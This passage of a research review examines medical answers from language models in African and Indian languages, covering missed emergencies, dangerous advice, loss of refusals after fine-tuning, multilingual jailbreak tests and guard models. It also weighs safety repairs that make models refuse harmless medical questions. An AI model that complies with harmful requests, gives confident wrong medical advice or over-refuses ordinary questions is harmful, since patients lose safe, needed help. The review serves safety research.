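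The study shows that the five local models' medical competence in English doesn't carry over to Hausa. None of them had been adapted to Hausa, so the study can't show whether adaptation would improve or worsen their answers.

### What counts as harm

The two raters agreed well on correctness, with a kappa of 0.70. On harm, kappa was only 0.22, even though they gave the same label to 82.8% of the answers. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

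κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Most answers were not harmful, so two raters who usually choose "not harmful" will often agree by chance. The published figures imply a chance agreement of about 78%. The observed agreement was 82.8%, so the agreement corrected for chance is (0.828 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.22.

One rater counted only harmful content as harm, while the other also counted a useless reply to someone who needed urgent help. Gabriel and colleagues then adopted a rule that any reply to an emergency is harmful if it fails to convey the urgent action, even if it is gibberish, but gibberish in response to an ordinary question is not. They wrote the rule after seeing the disagreements, and they say the new labels are not a second test of reliability.

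They say nearly all 22 disagreements concerned broken or evasive Hausa replies to emergencies. But the study has only 16 Hausa answers to emergency questions (three from each local model and one from the frontier model), so at least six disagreements must have been about something else. The drop from 38% to 25% suggests the same, because the rule removes harm labels only from replies to ordinary questions.

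Future studies could count dangerous advice and missed referrals separately, because a single harm label hides the difference between them and they need different fixes. For example, when a child can't drink, telling the parent to keep the child at home is dangerous, while a refusal to answer loses the parent time but may still leave them to go to the clinic on their own.

### The Dangerous Confidence Rate

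The study also proposes a measure for the worst kind of error, the Dangerous Confidence Rate:

Dangerous Confidence Rate = answers that are wrong, confident and unhedged / all answers

This rate is useful because it depends on the words a patient reads, whereas expected calibration error needs a model's internal probabilities, so the rate also works for closed models and full written answers. The paper defines the rate but doesn't report a value for any model. The raters recorded whether each answer hedged enough and whether its Hausa was fluent, but they did not rate confidence separately, so anyone calculating the rate must first decide how to infer confidence.

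The rate of confident wrong answers also depends on whether blank responses are counted in the denominator. Suppose two models are each asked 12 medical questions. The first gives two correct answers, four confident wrong ones and six blanks. The second gives eight correct answers and four confident wrong ones. Both have a rate of 4/12, or 33%, but two-thirds of the first model's readable answers are wrong, compared with one-third of the second's. Evaluators should also report the rate among readable answers, especially for small models that often return nothing.

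### Stronger models in Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Zulu

Larger studies support the idea that some strong models give good medical answers in low-resource languages. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Experts rated answers to about 500 of them on 11 measures, each scored from 1 to 5. Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o averaged more than 4.5 in English. On the 105 questions asked in Kinyarwanda, the four models that gave usable answers scored 0.15 points lower than in English, but still outscored Rwandan doctors and nurses who answered the same questions in writing.

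One of those four, DeepSeek R1, is an open model but far too large to run on a clinic's computer. An answer in Kinyarwanda cost less than half a cent on average. So where the internet connection is reliable, cost alone is a weak reason to choose a small local model for medical advice.

The Rwandan results apply to health workers who had learned to describe a case in full, including the patient's age and symptoms. Nurses rejected more than a fifth of the questions as incomplete or unclear, and a worried parent's message would often have failed that check. Raters also seemed to favor the models' long, structured answers over the clinicians' brief ones. The 0.15-point difference between the English and Kinyarwanda ratings is approximate because the ratings came from different questions, and an average over 11 measures can hide a few dangerous answers.

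*HealMed* gives the same 1,000 questions in every language, and two medical experts checked each translation. The five closed models scored 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in six languages with more data. The gap was larger for all the open models but varied widely. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B had almost the same overall accuracy, about 65%, yet Gemma's gap was 9.7 points and Qwen's was 26.8.

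On the multiple-choice questions in Zulu, Gemma averaged 46.3% and Qwen 15.7%, even though Qwen has more than twice as many parameters. Larger models can therefore fail too, and a team can gain a lot by choosing a parent model that already has some ability in the language.

The written answers in Swahili and Zulu had more basic problems. The AI judge found faulty medical terms in 50.0% of the Swahili answers and 64.2% of the Zulu ones, and the wrong language or a confusing mixture of languages in 17.0% and 30.9% respectively. These figures are rough, because the team compared the judge with medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, using 45 answers per language. The judge's and experts' scores were within one point of each other on 95.6% of the Thai answers but on only 64.4% of the Japanese ones.

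Other medical benchmarks are less useful for this question. In *AfriMed-QA* (2024), clinicians saw possible harm in only 2.2% of their ratings of GPT-4's answers to African medical questions, but the questions were in English. *Clinic* (2025) covers 15 languages and reports that models struggle with factual correctness. It also measures fairness, privacy and resistance to attacks, so it covers much more than whether a patient gets the right advice.

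### Medical fine-tuning outside English

In the Hausa study, the medical models MedGemma and BioMistral did no better than general-purpose models of similar size, and often did worse, though a health service might expect a medical model to be safer. Gabriel and colleagues suspect that medical training in English reduced the models' ability in other languages, but they couldn't test this directly without access to the medical training data. Another way to check would be to compare each medical model with the general-purpose model it came from, but the study didn't include those parent models.

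*HealMed* allows a better test because it includes both MedGemma 27B and Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model Google built MedGemma from. The table averages the four multiple-choice tests and the three sets of written answers.

| Measure | Language | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy (%) | English | 67.3 | 80.0 |
| | Swahili | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| | Zulu | 46.3 | 33.0 |
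| Written answers (1 to 5) | English | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| | Swahili | 3.33 | 3.47 |
| | Zulu | 3.06 | 2.95 |

Medical training raised scores by almost 13 points in English and less than one in Swahili, but lowered them by about 13 in Zulu. Part of the Zulu loss may be due to formatting. On one of the four tests, MedGemma scored 14.7%, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often failed to reply with a single letter. Without that test, the loss is about six points, which could be due to chance with so few questions.

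The results were milder for written answers, where MedGemma was no better than Gemma in English, slightly better in Swahili and slightly worse in Zulu. So medical training probably doesn't ruin a model of this size for African languages, but its benefits on English exams don't carry over to those languages. A team choosing between the two models for Swahili or Zulu has little reason to consider MedGemma's English scores.

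A more extreme case in the Rwandan study was Meditron 70B, a medical model based on Llama 2, which scored 3.99 in English but gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. Rutunda and colleagues didn't test Llama 2 itself, which may have been just as bad in Kinyarwanda.

### Leading questions

A patient's question often contains a false belief, as the tuberculosis question does. *Safer in Translation?* (Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle such beliefs about cancer. Native speakers translated 500 questions into Hindi, Marathi, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, with instructions to keep each false belief implicit. An AI judge decided whether the model's answer identified and corrected the belief.

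GPT-4o fully corrected between 78.0% and 85.6% of the false beliefs, depending on the language. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 47.5% in Hindi but only 10.0% in Tamil. Both models are old, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's results show that a model can be much worse at correcting patients in one Indian language than in another.

The English scores from the original benchmark are strangely low. GPT-4o corrected only 5.8% of the false beliefs in English, and Palnitkar and colleagues suggest that the grammar of the Indian languages makes corrections easier. More likely, the translations made the traps more obvious or the judge was more lenient. Each language had a single translator, the team didn't calibrate the judge for each language, and the English scores came from a different set of questions. Running the same 500 questions in English would resolve most of the uncertainty.

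### Missed emergencies

The best evidence on emergencies comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which used 3,153 WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to a maternal-health organization in India. The messages were in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. People labeled each one as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The models then did the same, using a list of emergency symptoms.

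The table shows results for the real emergencies, averaged over four of the strongest models in the study: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3 80B and DeepSeek V3.

| Model's label for a real emergency (%) | English | Local language, own script | Local language, Roman letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Not an emergency | 16.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Too vague to tell | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |

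The models missed about a third of emergencies in every column, including English, so language explains little of the failure. This is alarming for strong models that were given a symptom list. The kind of error did vary. When a model marks an emergency as vague, a service that replies with a follow-up question may still catch it. A message marked as no emergency may get only a reassuring reply, and the models marked about one in five emergencies this way in the local scripts. The messages differed between languages, so some of the variation could come from the cases themselves.

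The script also affected ordinary messages. Many people in India type their language in Roman letters (83% of the sampled Hindi messages were written this way), and the models were much more likely to call these messages too vague. Sarvam-M, an open model designed for Indian languages, still lost nearly seven points on a combined accuracy score when messages switched from the local script to Roman letters. Converting the messages back to the local script raised Qwen3's score from 70.5 to 78.0, almost the same as its score on messages originally written in that script.

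A model can also look good at catching emergencies by raising the alarm too often. Evaluators use two measures to detect this:

recall = emergencies the model flags / all emergencies

precision = emergencies the model flags / all messages the model flags

If 50 of 1,000 messages are emergencies, a model that flags every message as an emergency has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. It catches every emergency but also sends 950 people to the clinic who don't need urgent care.

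In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) describes making this mistake with a classifier meant to sort Kinyarwanda messages by urgency. The safety check measured only recall on the most critical cases, so one version passed even though it labeled almost every merely urgent case as critical. In another test, changing the capitalization altered the predicted urgency of 31.5% of messages, and a single typing error altered it for 21.0%.

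His project also shows that the right answer is hard to define. WHO's guide to emergency triage for children requires a health worker to examine the child, and a convulsion counts only if staff see it happen. A model has only the parent's message. Bayizere found no validated standard, in any language, for judging urgency from what a patient writes. No clinician had checked his labels either, so KinyaMed is more useful as a warning than as a benchmark.

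The wording of test messages needs the same care. Bayizere's first set was produced with machine translation by someone who didn't speak Kinyarwanda. A Kinyarwanda speaker who read it found grammatical sentences that no patient would say. These sentences lacked borrowed words such as "malaria", "pressure" and "sugar", which people use all the time. A model could pass a test in this formal language and still misunderstand real patients.

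### Before and after language adaptation

Very few studies compare a model's medical answers before and after it is adapted to a low-resource language. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) come close to making this comparison for accuracy in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*. They trained small models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) on medical questions in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Accuracy rose by an average of nearly 40% relative to the original models, and more than tripled in the best low-resource case.

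These are large gains for models that could run in a clinic. A relative gain of 40% would take a model from 40% correct to 56%. Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format, since the training data came from the same exam collections as the tests. A model that starts out replying with something other than an option letter can improve its score a lot by learning to give one. The tests also measure only whether the model picked the right option, not whether its wrong answers were dangerous.

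Good exam results don't rule out dangerous advice. GPT-OSS-20B, which is small enough to run on a good desktop computer, averaged 67.4% across the 12 languages, compared with 77.3% for the best of the 56 models that Yang and colleagues tested. But in Inuwa-Dutse's Hausa tests, GPT-OSS-20B recommended toxic local products.

The only comparison involving an adapted African model used just 20 invented cases. In *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, Gabriel and Yusuf (2026) gave these cases to N-ATLaS, the Nigerian model adapted from Llama, and to Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had to choose between COVID-19, another pneumonia and no disease.

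| Language of the case | Llama 3.1 8B correct (%) | N-ATLaS correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 80 | 85 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 65 | 55 |
| Yoruba-influenced English | 60 | 75 |

Each case counts for five percentage points, so the models differ by one, two and three cases. A difference of two cases can easily be chance, although Gabriel and Yusuf emphasise N-ATLaS's low score in Pidgin and call it a "Localisation Paradox". A stronger sign of a problem is that N-ATLaS gave a different diagnosis in Pidgin than in English for half of the patients, compared with 15% for Llama. Its score of 55% is also no better than answering "COVID-19" every time, which would be correct in 11 of the 20 cases.

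This test can't show what adaptation did to Llama, because the N-ATLaS model card doesn't identify the exact model it was adapted from, and none of the cases were in Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo, the languages N-ATLaS was made for. A better experiment would give N-ATLaS and that original model the same medical questions in Hausa, including emergencies and leading questions, and have Hausa-speaking clinicians score the answers. It would need many more than 24 questions. For example, an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harmful answers from 25% to 15% would require about 250 answers from each model.

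## Restoring safety after adaptation

A team whose adapted model answers dangerous requests can change the training data, edit the model's weights or add checks around the model. Most of these fixes aim to restore refusals. Some attempts have made models less safe, and some that worked also made models refuse more harmless questions, which is a serious problem for a health service.

### Filtering the training data

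Some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others, so a team can try to remove the worst ones before fine-tuning. MMSafe, the filter in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, identifies them from the chat model's hidden states.

To find the layers that matter most for refusals, the researchers strengthened and weakened each layer by 20% and compared the number of refusals. They used 36,000 harmful requests in 18 languages. They selected the layer with the largest total effect across languages, plus two more for each language.

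At each of these layers, MMSafe averages the hidden states for known safe question-and-answer pairs and for known unsafe ones, using 800 of each per language. It then scores every candidate training example x:

s(x) = cos(x, unsafe average) − cos(x, safe average)

An example with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the unsafe average and 0.60 to the safe one scores 0.10. The final score is the shared layer's score plus the mean of the two language-specific layers' scores. The team then trains only on the lowest-scoring 20% of examples.

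In four Llama and Qwen chat models, training on the filtered examples led to 61% fewer harmful answers on average than training on a random fifth of the data. The reduction was about 82% for a collection of examples already labeled safe, but only about 39% for Aya, a general collection of instructions in 65 languages. The Aya result is the better guide for adaptation teams because Aya is much closer to the data they would use.

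Filtering the data limited the loss of safety compared with random selection, but this comparison doesn't show how close the filtered models came to the original model's safety. The study also didn't test whether the models refuse harmless requests. The filter favors examples that resemble safe reference answers, and if many of those answers are refusals, it could make a model too cautious.

The search for important layers did not include any African languages. For languages outside the search, MMSafe relies on the shared layer alone, which worked less consistently in the Qwen models. The search, fine-tuning and evaluation took about 100 hours on A100 data-center processors.

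Discarding four-fifths of the examples is a small loss if a machine translated them, but a larger one if people wrote them, because a team may have very few of those, as the Chichewa team did. Many high-scoring examples were stories about crime or disaster, or harmless text with alarming words. The filter might therefore remove advice about poisoning and overdoses that a medical chatbot needs.

### Adding safety examples

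A more direct remedy is to include refusals in the fine-tuning data, as in the Indonesian experiment that made Sailor2 much safer. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested how few such examples are enough, though only in English. After they gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school math problems, it complied with 66.0% of harmful requests.

Their most reliable method, Dark Experience Replay, saves some safety examples along with the scores the safe model gave to each possible next token. Fine-tuning then minimizes:

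L = L_task + λ‖f(x) − z‖²

L_task is the ordinary loss on the math problems, z is the saved scores for a safety example x, f(x) is the current model's scores for it, and λ sets how much the safety examples count. The loss rises if the model drifts from its earlier behavior on those examples. With 250 saved examples, compliance was 0.5%. Math accuracy was 22.0%, compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

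Alssum and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which a tenth of the new training examples were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning led to 76.7% compliance. Replay reduced this to 2.3% with 250 saved examples and 3.5% with 50. Mixing safety examples into the training data, which is easier to set up, reduced it to 5.8%.

Replay also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous. In the same test, it refused 14.4% of them, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A parent's question about how much paracetamol is too much could easily fall into this group. The saved examples were all harmful requests paired with refusals, so adding similar-sounding harmless requests with helpful answers might reduce the problem.

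Another method, Learning without Forgetting, uses no safety examples and instead penalizes changes to the model's final hidden state during fine-tuning. Compliance was 2.7% and the refusal rate on the harmless requests was only 3.0%, but compliance rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the training data was harmful. The method may also suit language adaptation poorly, because a model can't learn much Chichewa if its hidden states have to stay the same.

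It is unclear how many safety examples a real adaptation project would need. The 250 examples equaled 5% of the math problems, but 5% of the Chichewa team's fine-tuning set would be about 36,000 examples. If the absolute number matters more than the percentage, a few hundred might be enough.

### Refusals copied from a stronger model

A team without safety examples can ask a stronger model to write them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with OpenAI's o1-mini in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They collected o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 prompts from a safety benchmark in ten languages and used LoRA to train three open chat models on those answers. They tested the trained models on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages.

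| Model | Harmful answers before training (%) | After training on all answers (%) | After removing "boundary" answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma averaged 19.7% over several runs, so its rise of 16.6 percentage points wasn't random variation. Llama's small rise could be due to chance. Training all of Gemma's weights instead of using LoRA gave a similar result, 19.8%.

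An AI judge classified 57.2% of o1-mini's supposed refusals as simple refusals and 33.1% as boundary answers, which discuss a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. These included answers about disputed history and replies to risky roleplay. A strong model can judge how far to go in such answers, but a small model that copies them may learn only to engage with the request.

Removing the boundary answers made Llama and Qwen safer than they were originally, but Gemma still gave more than twice as many harmful answers as it did originally. The experiment was preliminary, and it doesn't separate the effect of removing those answers from the effect of training on fewer examples. The models' math scores also fell, with Llama's dropping from 70.4% to 61.5% even when it was trained without the boundary answers.

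For a health service, removing every boundary answer from the training data would be a mistake. A worried parent needs careful answers on sensitive subjects, and a model trained only on flat refusals may stop giving them. It might be better to have people check the boundary answers and keep the good ones.

Some of the increase in harmful answers came from better comprehension. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were confused or irrelevant. After training, which did not include Swahili, that share fell by about ten percentage points, and harmful answers rose by about as much. Qwen had become better at Swahili without learning to refuse harmful requests in it. Llama gave slightly fewer harmful answers in Swahili and Javanese.

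### Safety training in the users' languages

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of restoring safety in a model already adapted to African languages. Its dataset has nearly 1,000 training prompts in each of ten languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Half the prompts are harmless and come with helpful answers. An AI model wrote the prompts and answers in English, Google's service translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations.

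The team added synthetic English examples about 40 countries and fine-tuned models on 46,306 examples in two formats. The plain format pairs each request with an answer. The structured format has the model label the request as safe or unsafe and name the type of harm before answering. The table gives an AI judge's average scores out of 100 for answers in the African languages.

| Model | Measure | Before | Plain format | Structured format |
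|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | Safety | 50.5 | 73.9 | 38.5 |
| | Cultural understanding | 58.2 | 47.8 | 32.9 |
| | Language quality | 39.4 | 55.0 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | Safety | 50.3 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| | Cultural understanding | 44.0 | 43.8 | 42.6 |
| | Language quality | 35.3 | 47.3 | 46.0 |

AfriqueQwen is a Qwen model adapted to African languages. The plain format made it much safer but lowered its cultural understanding score by ten points. The structured format made it worse on every measure. The test scenarios were new, but the same process produced the training and test prompts, so the gains may be smaller with real users.

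Training in the users' language doesn't reliably help, even when that language has plenty of data. Wu and Brandao (*AI Safety Lost in Translation*, 2026) compared safety fine-tuning in English alone with fine-tuning in both English and Italian on small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models. English-only training sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse. Bilingual training repeatedly did worse than the other remedies. Changing the instructions in the prompt was generally effective and takes almost no effort to try.

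### Repairing the weights

Merging an adapted model with the original chat model is the simplest repair at the level of the weights. Others try to change only the parts responsible for safety. Lemofouet and colleagues describe three:

- Soteria looks for the attention heads that contribute most to harmful answers in a given language, then adjusts only those. Attention heads are the components that let a model draw on earlier words in a text.
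- Sparse weight editing finds a small set of weights linked to safety in a high-resource language. It then calculates a transformation that moves the hidden states for harmful requests in other languages toward those that lead to refusals. The calculation is direct, so the model needs no further training.
- Layer swapping finds the layers that matter most for safety in a safe model and copies them into a model trained for a low-resource language.

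These methods suit models that detect harmful requests in a low-resource language but don't refuse them. An edit can't help much if the model misunderstands the request.

The review reports that all three weight repairs reduced unsafe behavior with little loss of ability. Sparse weight editing was tested by its developers in eight languages on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Layer swapping improved results on MultiJail, which includes Swahili and Javanese. But the review gives no effect sizes for these methods and no refusal rates for harmless requests. It also presents o1-mini's refusals as a safety improvement and the failure as a caveat, although all three models gave more harmful answers in the main experiment. Its summaries are therefore enough reason to try the weight repairs but not to rely on them.

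Layer swapping also requires two models with matching architectures and, like merging, probably works best when both came from the same pretrained weights.

### Guard models

A guard model screens requests or answers without changing the chat model. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) trained guards with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters for English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese.

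The table shows how well guards separate harmful from harmless text. The scores summarize precision and recall across all thresholds for flagging text, and 100 is perfect. Each cell gives the English score, followed by the average for the seven other languages.

| Guard | Everyday requests on local topics | Requests for culturally harmful content | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-Guard 4B | 99.3 / 98.8 | 58.3 / 61.2 | 73.7 / 69.4 |
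| SEA-Guard 12B | 99.5 / 99.0 | 59.7 / 61.7 | 75.4 / 73.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 98.7 / 98.0 | 54.2 / 47.6 | 74.4 / 71.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97.4 / 95.6 | 55.4 / 44.1 | 68.0 / 65.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 97.2 / 95.3 | 52.2 / 55.7 | 56.5 / 54.0 |

SEA-Guard's advantage is largest on requests for culturally harmful content, such as a post encouraging people to break a local taboo, but its scores on these requests are still only around 60. The 12B model's scores differ by less than one point across the Southeast Asian languages. When *SEA-SafeguardBench* tested earlier guards and general-purpose models, Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores.

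Building such a guard takes resources that few small teams have. Tasawong and colleagues generated 870,000 training examples per language, using an AI model that judged each one ten times. Native speakers checked only a sample and rated 79.5% of it as high quality. Another 8.2% had poor writing and wrong labels, mostly in Burmese.

Existing guard models do much worse in African languages. Azime and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 9B had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 53.1%, and nearly half of the guards scored no higher. Random guessing would score about 50%, because half the test prompts were harmful. Llama Guard mostly missed harmful requests, while several other guards flagged too many harmless ones.

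General-purpose models were often better at labeling requests as safe or unsafe. The 9-billion-parameter AfriqueQwen model scored 90.6% on this task, but its own answers scored only 55.1 out of 100 for safety. A team could therefore have the same model label each request before answering it. This would add some delay but need no second model in memory. The idea is promising, but the study didn't test it.

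Azime and colleagues also trained a guard with only 270 million parameters, which would take up about half a gigabyte. They describe it as competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, but ShieldGemma scored low, so the comparison is weak evidence that the small guard works well. Tasawong and colleagues chose not to train a guard with 500 million parameters because they considered models of that size too unreliable. A team should test the small guard on its own users' messages before relying on it.

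### Why guards miss wrong medical advice

The small AfriGuard model checks only the user's request. If a tuberculosis patient asks whether to stop treatment after two months, the guard lets the question through because the question itself is harmless. If the chat model then answers yes, the guard does not check that answer.

SEA-Guard can check answers too, and its definition of harm includes information that could hurt someone. But a guard would need medical knowledge that the chat model lacked, including how long treatment lasts, to recognize that "you can stop now" is more dangerous than "keep taking your medicines". SEA-Guard's training data covers 53 topics, including food, religion, elections and the healthcare system, but not how to treat diseases.

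A guard can also miss answers that fail to refer someone to care, because those answers may contain nothing to block. A simple rule could help by showing urgent advice whenever a message mentions a known danger sign. Native speakers would have to list the ways people describe those signs, including misspellings and borrowed words.

Restoring refusals doesn't fix these errors either. Label smoothing may make a model less confident in a wrong dose, but it doesn't train the model to give the correct dose.

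### Choosing a remedy with few people and little computing power

| Remedy | Work for native speakers | Computing needed | Evidence in low-resource languages | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions in the prompt | Checking answers | Almost none | None here; tested in Italian | Unknown |
| Added safety examples | Correcting translations and checking answers | Little if fine-tuning is already planned | Ten African languages, Javanese and Sundanese | More refusals in an English test |
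| Data filtering | Preparing reference examples, or none with the shared layer only | About 100 processor-hours in the study | Tests included Swahili and Javanese | Not measured |
| Edits to the weights | Checking answers | Probably little | Layer-swapping test included Swahili and Javanese | Unknown |
| Ready-made guard | Testing it on local messages | A second model running alongside the first | Good results in Southeast Asia, poor in Africa | Depends on the alarm threshold |

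For a small team, the obvious first step is a safety instruction in the prompt. If the team trained from a pretrained model, merging with the chat version also takes little compute. Added safety examples have the best evidence in low-resource languages, so they are the next thing to try. AfriGuard's data is public, so teams working in Hausa or Yoruba can start from it, but it doesn't include Chichewa.

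Annotators' time is best spent on a few hundred examples that matter locally. At two minutes each, correcting 500 translated examples would take about 17 hours and cost about $300 at the $18 an hour that SEA-Guard's annotators earned. Half of the examples could be harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those about overdoses, snakebites or ending a treatment early. The team should use the plain request-and-answer format and repeat the same harmful and harmless tests after every change.

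How many refusals of harmless questions a team can accept depends on who uses the service. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 messages are harmful. A repair that lowers compliance with harmful requests from 50% to 10% prevents four harmful answers. If it also raises refusals of harmless questions from 1% to 5%, about 40 more people are refused help. That might be worthwhile for a public chatbot that attracts people looking for ways to hurt others. On a maternal-health line, where most messages come from people who need care, it could easily do more harm than good.

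## Local validation in practice: who tests these systems, and how

After repairing a model, a team has to test it in the language its users speak, but for most languages nobody has published a safety test. Health services that already answer patients in these languages therefore mostly have to do their own testing. They publicly report how many messages they handle in detail, but disclose very little about how many emergencies they miss.

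### Which African languages have a safety test

Africa has more than 2,000 languages. The studies in earlier sections, together with a benchmark called UbuntuGuard, test safety in at least 16 of them, counting Twi as a form of Akan. Some of these tests are tiny, such as the one in Igala.

In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which African languages should get safety benchmarks next. They compared the amount of web text in each language, how well Google's Gemini translates into it, how many people speak it and whether it has speakers in a country with a national AI policy. They then sorted the languages into four levels.

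| Level | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully ready | 15 | Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba, Kinyarwanda, Chichewa (listed as Nyanja) |
| Mostly ready | 10 | Twi, Xhosa, Oromo, Tumbuka |
| Emerging | 33 | Wolof, Tigrinya, Lingala, Luganda |
| Foundational support needed | All others | Tigré, Wolaytta |

"Ready" here means that researchers have enough to start building a safety test, not that models are safe in the language. Hausa is in the top level even though small local models gave harmful medical answers in it. Some criteria are also loose proxies, such as having a national AI policy, which doesn't make a language easier to test. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had one.

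*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests guard models in ten African languages. Each item contains a short set of rules and a conversation, and the guard has to decide whether the assistant broke the rules. The paper credits 155 experts from six countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders.

The experts were less involved than readers might assume from that number. They had written questions for an earlier Google project, and Abdullahi and colleagues used some of the English ones as starting points, so the experts influenced the topics. But GPT-5 wrote the rules that defined safe behavior, five to eight for each question. Two open models then wrote the conversations, and Google Translate translated everything. Four volunteers, one each for Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, checked 20 items apiece.

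The team used those 80 checks to set a cutoff for an automatic translation score and discarded every item below it. That removed 290 of the 388 Igbo test items and left 39 in Chichewa. Tumbuka scored close to zero, and the team dropped it, although Azime and colleagues rate it mostly ready. All 345 Ewe items passed, but no Ewe speaker checked any of them. Models later made the most errors in Ewe when the rules stayed in English, which could mean that the models are weak in Ewe or that bad translations passed the cutoff.

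The table gives F1 scores for some of the 15 models that the team tested.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The team generated one compliant and one violating conversation for each question, so a guard that flagged everything would score about 67. Llama Guard and PolyGuard scored lower than that in every column. Eleven of the 15 models did better when the rules stayed in English, perhaps because the translations were often poor. Teams that give a guard written rules can therefore start with English ones. But the test measures whether a guard can apply rules, so a high score doesn't show that a chatbot's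 medical answers are correct.

### A message's path through PROMPTS

PROMPTS, the text-message service that Jacaranda Health runs for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya, combines an adapted open model with nurses. According to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026), the service received about 15,000 questions a day in September 2026. About 700,000 women use it each year, through public clinics in 24 counties. They write in English, Swahili or Sheng, a Nairobi mixture of the two.

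A screening program first estimates how urgent the message is. In *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe the version that Jacaranda began using in June 2022. They started from XLM-RoBERTa, an open model that predicts missing words in about 100 languages, and trained it further on about 940,000 of the mothers' messages. They then trained it to sort messages into 58 subjects, such as bleeding or back pain, using about 108,000 messages that helpdesk staff had labeled.

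Medical experts gave each subject a risk score. The program multiplies each score by the probability that the message is about that subject and adds up the results:

urgency = Σᵢ (probability of subject i) × (risk score of subject i)

This averaging can hide a small chance of something serious. Suppose the program gives a message a 90% chance of being about tiredness, with a risk score of 1, and a 10% chance of being about heavy bleeding, with a risk score of 10. Its urgency is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. A message that is certainly about back pain, with a risk score of 3, would go ahead of it in the queue. A safer rule would flag any message whose chance of being about something dangerous exceeds a low threshold. Jacaranda may have changed the formula since 2022.

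The screening flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent, or roughly 1,050 a day if that share applies to all 15,000 daily questions. These messages skip the AI system's reply and go to a queue for nurses, who can look up the woman's earlier questions and call her. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that helpdesk staff responded to high-priority messages within a minute in 2021 and 2022.

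The other messages get an automated reply. In the 2022 version, if the program identified the subject with more than 75% confidence, it sent a standard text that clinicians had approved, then asked whether this had answered the question. Any response other than "yes", including silence, alerted the helpdesk. This is a sensible safeguard, but it can miss false reassurance, because a woman who wrongly believes her symptoms are harmless may well reply "yes".

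Jacaranda has since moved from standard texts to answers generated by a language model. *Building Maternal Health LLMs for Low-Resource Settings*, a 2025 demonstration paper, describes UlizaMama, a model based on Llama 3 that was answering more than 12,000 questions a day. An automated system checks the quality of its answers while the service runs. Nurses also audit answers, and Jacaranda employs 18 nurses to monitor the service around the clock.

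Those nurses can't read every reply before it goes out. If all 18 worked eight hours every day, they would have 144 hours a day. The screening leaves about 13,950 questions unflagged each day, and reading them at one minute each would take 232 hours, not counting calls to women with urgent problems. Most routine answers therefore probably reach mothers without a nurse reading them first, and the quality of the service depends heavily on the screening program and the automatic auditor.

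Jacaranda's auditor also needs to be tested separately in each language. The AI judge that Akinode and colleagues checked was less reliable in Hausa than in Swahili, and the auditor could have the same weakness, although it checks for different mistakes.

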